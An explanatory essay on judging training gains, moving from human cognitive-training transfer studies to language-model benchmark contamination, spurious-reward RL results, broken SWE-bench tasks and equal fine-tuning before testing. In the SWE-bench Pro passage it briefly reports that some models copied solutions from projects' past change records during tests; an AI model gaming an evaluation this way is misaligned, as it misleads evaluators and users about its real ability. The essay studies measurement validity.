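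Developers of cognitive training hope that demanding mental exercise will strengthen abilities people use in nearly everything, a more ambitious goal than preparing them for a particular test. The most studied kind trains working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In a typical exercise, called n-back, a person watches a series of items and reports whenever one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. People with a larger working memory tend to do better on reasoning tests, at school and at work, so training it seemed a promising way to improve all three.

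*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which pools other meta-analyses, and covers 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. The method also estimates whether the averages for different groups and programmes differ by more than sampling error would produce.

They built three models. The first measured near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tasks. The second measured far transfer, from the same training to tests of abilities such as reasoning, language and processing speed. The third added far-transfer results from music lessons, chess lessons, video games and exergames, which combine mental and physical exercise.

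Each model used four sets of results to account for two possible sources of error, the placebo effect and publication bias. People who know they are in a training programme may try harder or expect to improve, which can raise their scores. An active control group, which spends the time on another demanding activity, should benefit from this effect about equally. Publication bias arises because small studies that find nothing often go unpublished, which leaves the small studies with large effects. The researchers usually corrected for it by plotting each study's effect against its standard error and extending the trend to a standard error of zero.

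| Average effect (standard deviations) | All studies | All studies, corrected for publication bias | Active control groups only | Active control groups only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training on memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training on other abilities | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes on other abilities | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

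About two thirds of the near-transfer effect remained after both checks, but none of the far-transfer effect did. The near-transfer effect was larger in children than in adults. Average far-transfer effects differed between programmes and age groups by no more than sampling error would produce.

The exact zero depends partly on a choice the researchers made. Where their test found no sign of a real effect, they generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. This pulls the average down and makes the programmes look more alike than they may be. But the choice matters little to the main result, because comparing against active control groups reduces far transfer to 0.03 or 0.04 without any correction. The evidence on some programmes is thin. For example, only three studies of chess had an active control group, and their combined result is compatible with anything from a small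 loss to a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation.

Even the improvement on memory tasks may not mean that trainees' working memory grew. Sala and colleagues argue that a larger working memory should have improved reasoning too, since the two are closely related. Reasoning did not improve, so they think trainees probably just got better at a family of similar tasks.

Researchers who defend cognitive training have reported larger average effects. Au, Jaeggi and colleagues (2015) found that n-back training raised scores by 0.24 standard deviations on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Bediou and colleagues (2018) found an effect of 0.34 for action video games. Sala and colleagues reply that the n-back effect disappears in studies with active control groups, and that the pattern of video game results points to publication bias.

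Pergher and colleagues (2019) object to the averaging. Training programmes differ in their tasks and outcome tests, and hardly anyone has repeated a study exactly, so an average near zero could hide a few designs that work. But if only some designs worked, results should vary more than chance predicts, and those on far transfer generally don't. This is good evidence against large effects in some programmes, but weaker evidence against small ones. The median study had about 20 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.30 reliably takes about 175. With trials this small, a programme with a true effect of 0.1 would be very hard to distinguish from the rest.

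### From students to models

A developer can avoid the self-selection problem completely by comparing a post-trained model with a copy saved before post-training. The two versions have identical histories up to that point, so there is no equivalent of the wealthier, more motivated student. One comparison is still not enough, because random elements of training, such as the order of the examples, can give two runs on the same data different scores. The developer may need to repeat the training several times to learn how much of a gain is due to chance.

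Outsiders seldom have the earlier copy, so they compare a company's new model with its previous one or with a competitor's. These models may also differ in size, pretraining data and training compute. Like the SAT researchers, outsiders can adjust only for the differences they know about.

Developers also choose which results to publish. In the survey that Briggs used in 2001, about 8 per cent of students who never took an entrance exam had attended a commercial course. Some may have skipped the exam because the preparation went badly, which would make coaching look better than it was. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the best one creates the same bias. Publication bias can be worse for models than for people because an extra benchmark run costs far less than an extra trial.

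A copy of the model trained on unrelated material can serve as the active control group. In an invented example, a developer trains one copy on Python problems, trains another for just as long on cookery questions, and leaves a third alone. They score 58, 56 and 50 on a law test. Python training seems to have added 8 points, but cookery training added 6, perhaps because either kind of training teaches a model to finish its answers in the required form. Only 2 points are specific to Python, and an evaluator without the cookery copy would have reported all 8 as far transfer from programming to law.

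A model with fixed weights does not learn from taking a test, so an evaluator can give it the identical questions before and after training, as well as an alternative form, without correcting for a practice effect. But contamination can still give the model an advantage from training on the exact questions. Kulik and colleagues knew which people had practised on the identical form, whereas an outside evaluator usually doesn't know whether the training data contained the test, because the data are vast and developers often keep them secret.

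We can't use the sizes of the human effects to predict how many benchmark points preparation should add to a model's score. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations is a fraction of the spread in scores among the students who took a test. There is no comparable population of models, and the spread among any ten of them depends on which ten someone picks.

It is also uncertain whether the lack of far transfer carries over to AI models. Sala and colleagues argue that it occurs because people acquire expertise largely by learning patterns specific to one field. A neural network may or may not store its skills this separately. People in these trials also trained for only weeks or months, whereas a model can attempt more problems in post-training than a person could in a lifetime.

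Elicitation can also look like far transfer. Training a model on mathematics could raise its score on a law test by getting it to write out its reasoning about law it had already read in pretraining. People can also underperform, through nerves or lack of effort, but they have read far less than a model has. A subject missing from post-training may fill millions of pages of the pretraining data, so it is hard to judge how far a test is from a model's training.

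Working memory and reasoning are closely related across people, but in cognitive training experiments, training one did not improve the other. Similarly, even if scores on two benchmarks rise and fall together across many models, training a model for the first may not raise its score on the second.

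## Testing models on fresh versions of public benchmarks

Benchmark questions can get into a model's training data as verbatim copies. For example, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to code repositories that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. Less direct forms are harder to find. Someone may reword a question for a homework site or explain how to solve it on a forum. A model trained on the benchmark may also generate very similar practice problems, which another developer then uses for training.

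### Ways to detect contamination

A developer can search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, then delete the matching passages. This search misses paraphrases because they share few such runs with the test. Comparing passages by meaning catches more of them, but the developer then has to decide how similar a passage must be to count as a match.

Outsiders seldom have a model's training data, but they can ask the model to finish a question from its opening words. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama3.1-8B, a general model of similar size from Meta. They gave each model the first 60 per cent of each problem in several mathematics tests and counted how often it produced the rest exactly.

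| Test | Questions | Completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed exactly by Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (US school competition) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder US competition) | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Given only the first 60 per cent of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. It could hardly have worked out so many answers from the partial text alone. In one example, a related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which asks whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly.

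However, models can guess the endings of some problems they haven't seen. Given the first 80 per cent of the text, Qwen completed 17 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 10 per cent, although the exam took place after both models were trained. A completion rate is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison model or a set of questions known to be new. A rate near zero also doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated, because a model may have memorised an answer but not the wording of the question.

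The table also shows the value of comparing questions from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Qwen completed a fifth of the problems from the 2024 AIME and none from 2025. LiveCodeBench allows the same comparison in programming by collecting new problems from contest websites and recording when each one appeared. An evaluator can then score a model only on problems newer than its training data. A drop in accuracy at the cutoff suggests contamination. Harder contests could also cause a drop, but models with other cutoffs should then drop at the same date.

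A date split works only if someone keeps publishing comparable questions. If no one does, evaluators can write new questions to the old test's specification, as with the parallel form in the 1991 school study.

### New questions for GSM8K

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 word problems that require only basic arithmetic. By June 2024, the best models were solving over 95 per cent of its test questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much of this success came from contamination. Their company, Scale AI, had people write a new set of problems, GSM1k, without help from language models.

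Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve, and wrote a new problem that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved every new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a further review. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

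The new problems seem to have matched the old ones closely. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two weak models trained before GSM8K was released, did about equally well on both sets.

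Models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral's family did worse on GSM1k. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Gemini, GPT and Claude models scored about the same on both, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k, which may be a little easier. On a test of just over 1,200 questions, the score of a model that solves four fifths of them can easily differ by 3 points by chance, so a pattern across a whole family is better evidence than any one model's drop.

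Zhang and colleagues consider two reasons why frontier models' scores fell so little. Their developers may have been more careful to keep GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A small drop is therefore not evidence of clean training data, since a memorised answer adds nothing to the score on a question the model could have solved anyway. Even the models that dropped most could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of them.

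To test whether memorisation had caused the drops, the researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models usually assign higher probability to text they were trained on. These probabilities correlated only loosely with the drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it using a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K's solutions reached it through this scorer. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems.

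### Random rewards and the Qwen models

In June 2025 Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported a result that made many earlier gains on mathematics tests look doubtful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4 per cent. In the method they used, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

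(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. The researchers kept this procedure but replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
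| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The random rewards serve as a control, like the active control group in a cognitive training study. Only 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain depended on the rewards being correct. But the gain from random rewards was largely confined to Qwen models. Random rewards did little for Llama models or for OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes lowered their scores.

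Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running it. Before training, about 65 per cent of its answers on MATH-500 contained code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the others 28.0 per cent. Random rewards raised the share with code to over 90 per cent. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, a share of 90 per cent would give an overall accuracy of

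0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6

That is a gain of about 8 points. Even using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points, so more frequent use of code can't by itself explain a gain of 21.4 points.

A month later, Wu and colleagues proposed that the training had cued Qwen to recall answers it had memorised. The main alternative explanation was that Qwen is so strong at mathematics that almost any training helps it. If so, random rewards should also work on problems that Qwen can't have seen. To test this, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes.

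The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. For a model's answer a and a true answer b, the researchers used

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 100.4 where the truth is 100 earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.002 = 0.798.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, first with five-step expressions and then with ten-step ones. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step expressions, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the answer format. These gains faded on ten-step expressions. When the researchers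 rewarded wrong answers, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse on MATH-500 when questions are in the official chat format, and that much of the improvement from RL only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Grading methods can also affect scores. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a finding that the way a grader extracts the final answer can shift scores on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, by up to 10 points.

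Shao and colleagues' results on AIME also fit the contamination account. Training with random rewards raised the score on the 2024 exam by 10.2 points. On the 2025 exam, which is newer than the models' training data, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, so this is only supporting evidence.

Wu and colleagues attribute random rewards' ability to push a model in a particular direction to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that restrains how far an update can move each word's probability, typically to within 20 per cent of its old value. Under random rewards, clipping tends to push a probability back down when it passes the upper limit and back up when it passes the lower one. For a word with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a word with a probability of 0.85,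 the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Words that were already likely therefore become more likely. Wu and colleagues think that on MATH-500 these words belong to memorised answers. Shao and colleagues, in a 2026 revision of their paper, also attribute the effect to clipping, but think it amplifies habits such as writing code.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both versions. They calculate that clipping is too weak to improve a model by itself, and they found that random rewards improved Llama models too. They argue that the outcome depends on how accurate the model already is, because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

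Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used a copy of OLMo 2 from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining in which developers use more carefully selected data. In one experiment, they trained it with random rewards on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem with random text. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on computer-generated school problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The model can't have been recalling answers, because this training contained no problems and the test problems were new.

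The best of 32 runs overstates the typical gain, though. In a related experiment with 16 runs per condition, average gains ranged from 0.6 to 13.7 points, so a study with few runs could easily miss the effect. The model may also have practised similar problems during mid-training, since that data included task-focused material.

Contamination probably accounts for much of Qwen's 21.4-point gain on MATH-500, and existing skills or habits for some of the rest. In either case, the training elicited what the model had already learned, because rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics.

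### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

Realistic software tasks take more work to replace than arithmetic problems. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses faults that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a repair. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Model developers soon reported scores on it for most new models.

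OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure frontier coding ability in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. To check for faults, engineers re-examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers per problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests require details that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour beyond what the bug report describes. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the programmers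 had fixed at the same time.

If no model could pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge, and all the others were sound, the highest honest score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6 per cent

The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Progress on the test may have slowed because models were near its ceiling, in which case the scores understated real progress.

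Contamination has the opposite effect, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests pass only if the code has a new setting called edit_only, which the problem description does not require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software being fixed, had added this setting in about version 4.1.

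OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to draw out what they had memorized. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the report and the exact code change, with line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the lines that a fix had removed, including a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the condition that another fix had added.

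These examples vary in strength. The lines that Claude recited were in the old version of the project, so the model may have learned them from the project's code rather than the benchmark. GPT-5.2's hint was that the program should not query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer might have guessed much of that fix. Gemini's answer is much harder to explain without exposure to the problem itself. OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions, but it does not count the affected problems or estimate how many points contamination added.

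Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a similar benchmark with longer tasks from more projects. The same questioning method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro at about 30 per cent. The Decoder, a news site, reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A model can do this during the test even if its training data is uncontaminated.

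Newer benchmarks also change how they grade the work. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from a company that sells a coding agent, uses criteria based on what the people who maintain open-source projects would accept. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Compared with version 1.1, the model solutions change 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines of code on average. These were the scores in late October 2026:

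| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The five models scored within 8 points of one another on the old version, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 21 points on the new one. Preparation for the old version's kind of task may explain more of the old scores of the three models with the largest drops, or those models may be weaker at large changes. Zhang and colleagues could largely rule out a difference in difficulty because they had matched GSM1k to GSM8K. Cognition deliberately made its new version harder, so the drops don't show that the old scores were inflated.

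Models also score well below the maximum on code that was never public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses tasks from companies' private code, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8 per cent. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so a different selection could easily change the figure.

### Practice on the question type

A model that has practised the question type can still pass a fresh test, as the pupils did on the parallel form in the 1991 study. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) points out that models can learn the form and structure of a benchmark's questions even when every number in them is new. It cites research that attributes about 20 percentage points of GPT-3 models' scores on older benchmarks to such learning.

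Zhang and colleagues suggest two ways developers could raise a GSM8K score without training on its test questions. They could save many copies of a model during training and release the one that scores best on GSM8K. That copy's lead is partly luck with those particular questions, so it should shrink on GSM1k. Developers could also collect thousands of similar word problems for training, which would raise scores on both sets and leave no gap between them to detect.

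Wu and colleagues' experiment with accurate rewards has the same limitation. Qwen can't have memorised the 300 test expressions, and its improvement on them was real. But it had trained on 700 expressions from the same generator, so we can't tell from this result whether it also got better at algebra or word problems.

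## Giving every model the same preparation

Testing a model on new questions can't show whether it has practised that type of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) therefore proposes giving every model the same practice before the test, so that none has an advantage from having practised more.

Their term "training on the test task" covers any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 added instructions with example answers to their pretraining data, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. Less directly, Google and Meta chose the mix of pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixes led to good benchmark results.

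The researchers do not consider any of this cheating, because it requires no test questions and because people want language models to answer questions, which predicting the next word teaches only indirectly. The researchers compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude at home were better prepared. The organisers did not ban this, and other athletes took it up. A ban on training on the test task would also be hard to enforce, since outsiders rarely see the training data.

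### Older and newer models at equal compute

The study covers 56 base models, which have had pretraining but no separate post-training. They range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers included only models whose developers had disclosed the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), because this allows an estimate of the computing operations used in pretraining:

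C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, and training it on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took a similar 7.2 × 10²³.

The two main tests were MMLU, a set of knowledge questions with four options each, and GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems described earlier. The researchers divided the models at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention training on the test task around then. Moving the date to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference.

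A newer model may score higher just because its developer used more compute. To separate the two influences, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy and r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25 per cent on MMLU. Extra compute C makes no difference up to a threshold c, beyond which accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. ε is random error.

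The advantage of newer models over older ones was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for three passes. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant. Older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored at the level of guessing improved by more than ten points.

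The adjustment also changed how model families compared. Before fine-tuning, models from Pythia, an older family whose pretraining text probably contained little that resembled the tests, all scored no better than guessing, and Qwen 1.5 did better than Llama 2 for the same compute. After fine-tuning, the scores of all three families rose with compute in much the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56 models, and one moved 21.

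These results concern efficiency. Newer models with more compute still scored higher, and Llama 3 8B about matched Llama 2 70B with a ninth of the parameters, which makes it much cheaper to run. But the best score achievable with a given amount of compute had improved much less since November 2023 than the raw results suggested. The researchers measured this improvement as the area between two curves, and the adjustment reduced that area to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

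The finding that newer models have no remaining advantage is more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the remaining difference has a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. Newer models are therefore unlikely to be more than about 1.5 points better on MMLU for the same compute, but they could still be 6 points better on GSM8K.

The researchers tested whether the adjustment can remove an advantage gained from practice by first fine-tuning some older models on the practice data. This put them 8.6 points ahead of untouched older models on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups then reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test. The fine-tuned older models also looked much like newer ones. A program using compute and GSM8K scores to tell them apart was right 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for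 guessing. With untouched older models, it was right 73.9 per cent of the time.

The fine-tuning settings might have favoured older models, so the researchers repeated the MMLU comparison using the best available learning rate for each newer model. The newer models' estimated advantage changed from −0.5 to 0.5 points, which is still consistent with chance. The researchers also found a similar pattern in 36 instruction and chat models, most of which had been post-trained.

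### Question format and sudden abilities

Two further benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), helped show what the newer models had learned. Evaluators usually score both by the cloze method, in which the prompt doesn't list the options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as its choice. The researchers also rewrote both tests in MMLU's format, where the prompt lists the options and the model picks one by letter.

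| Difference between newer and older models (percentage points) | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the two differences in the middle column are statistically significant. The questions and answers are the same in every column, so newer models did better because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more of the answers. The same was true of MMLU, where cloze scoring cut the difference to 0.8 points.

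This is also evidence against contamination as the main cause, since a model that had memorised the answers to ARC should do better with cloze scoring too. Results on GPQA and MuSR support this. Neither benchmark was likely to be in the training data, because access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was fairly new. Newer models led on both, but the lead fell to 0.2 points or less after all the models had practised multiple choice. Developers can therefore prepare models for a test even when its questions are secret.

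Question format also helps explain emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability at a certain scale. On MMLU, small models do no better than guessing, but scores rise sharply once models pass a certain amount of compute. This makes forecasting difficult, because tests on small models don't show how larger ones will perform. The researchers tested older models at several points during fine-tuning to see whether practice changed the pattern.

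| Practice questions | Compute at which MMLU scores rise above guessing (operations) | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that a straight line against log C accounts for. After 64,000 questions, the line accounts for nearly all of the variation, and the threshold has dropped to less than a twentieth of the original compute, from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M.

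To get a mark on MMLU, a model must know the answer and also match it to the right letter. Small models are bad at the matching and tend to choose A whatever the question. Suppose a model knows 40 per cent of the answers but can't use the letters. It scores 25 per cent, the same as a model that knows nothing. A slightly larger model with the same knowledge that can use the letters gets those 40 per cent right and guesses a quarter of the rest:

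40 + 60 / 4 = 55

A model's knowledge can grow gradually with scale while its score stays flat and then jumps. Practice teaches small models to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, so their scores show the gradual growth. Cloze scoring has a similar effect without any training, and the researchers recommend it for knowledge tests where smooth forecasts matter.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier attributed emergence to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit to a model that is getting closer to the right answer. They suggested using the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model assigns to each option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on MMLU and still found a sharp rise. The format explanation predicts this, because a model that can't use the letters spreads its probability over them regardless of the answers they stand for.

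After fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems, models also began to beat guessing on GSM8K at lower compute, but GSM8K has no multiple-choice letters to learn. The fine-tuning may have taught small models some mathematics as well as how to set out an answer, so the format explanation is well supported only for multiple-choice tests.

### Agreement between rankings

In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether equal preparation also makes different benchmarks rank models more similarly. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they fine-tuned it on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training questions. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. This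 produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two benchmarks rank every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that the two benchmarks agree on only half the pairs.

| Average agreement (Kendall's τ) | Tested directly | After equal preparation |
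|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The nine language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The overall rise in agreement means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically disagreed on the order of 24 per cent of pairs of models before preparation and 12 per cent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Under direct testing, even benchmarks of the same kind often ranked models differently, so a buyer looking for a model that is good at mathematics could have picked a different one depending on which mathematics benchmark they used. Preparation also increased the share of variation in scores explained by a single general factor.

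Fine-tuning might have produced this agreement artificially, for example by making all the models alike except in size. To address this, Zhang and colleagues measured each model's perplexity, which is how badly it predicts text, before any fine-tuning, using documents written after the models' release. For base models, the perplexity ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order must have existed already. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

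Size may still account for much of the agreement. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any two sensible tests should rank the largest above the smallest. Buyers usually choose between models of similar size, and an average over all pairs is less informative about those choices. The direct tests also gave the models no worked examples, which probably increased the disagreement due to format. The researchers had dropped six candidate benchmarks after fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. The method may work less well on benchmarks like those.

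### Limits of the method

Equal preparation measures what a model can do after further training, which is not always what people want to know. A firm that will use a model without further training should look at the unprepared score. If its work resembles multiple-choice questions, the newer models' 7-point lead is a real benefit. The researchers accept this. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a blog post by Zhang (2026), recommends the unprepared score to people who need a model that works immediately and the prepared score to people who plan to fine-tune one.

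The method also requires fine-tuning each model, and the companies behind many leading models keep the weights private and restrict fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues respond that the problem lies with the companies, and that wider use of the method would give them a reason to allow it, but this doesn't help an evaluator who has to compare closed models now. The evaluator could put worked examples in the prompt instead, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already included five in every prompt, and newer models still led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A few examples were evidently much less effective than fine-tuning, at least for base models of that period.

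A more basic worry is that equal preparation could erase a real advantage. Suppose a developer makes a model better at arithmetic by improving its general pretraining data. If 600,000 practice problems bring an older model up to the same level, the adjusted scores will be equal, and the better pretraining will seem to have had no effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that practice stops helping after a certain amount and that every model in their study reached that point. Older models did catch up, which supports the assumption. But they could have caught up by learning either the format or arithmetic itself, and the researchers attribute the newer models' lead to training on the test task in both cases.

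The researchers also suggest that "higher quality" pretraining data may often just contain more material that resembles the tests. They cite DCLM-Baseline, a successful dataset whose creators selected documents that resembled a popular post-training dataset. Where this is true, better general training and training on the test task are partly the same thing. The cloze results resolve this question fairly well for knowledge questions, since newer models had no clear advantage there even before fine-tuning, but there is no comparable check for mathematics.

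Results on harder tests give some evidence that newer models have a real advantage. On MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, fine-tuning removed only 19 per cent of their lead and left 2.4 points. On the hardest problems in MATH, it removed a third. The researchers think their practice data did not fit these tests well. Most of the practice questions had four options, so models had little training in choosing E, F or G. When the researchers deleted six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. That supports their explanation, but a real advantage of a point or two is still possible.

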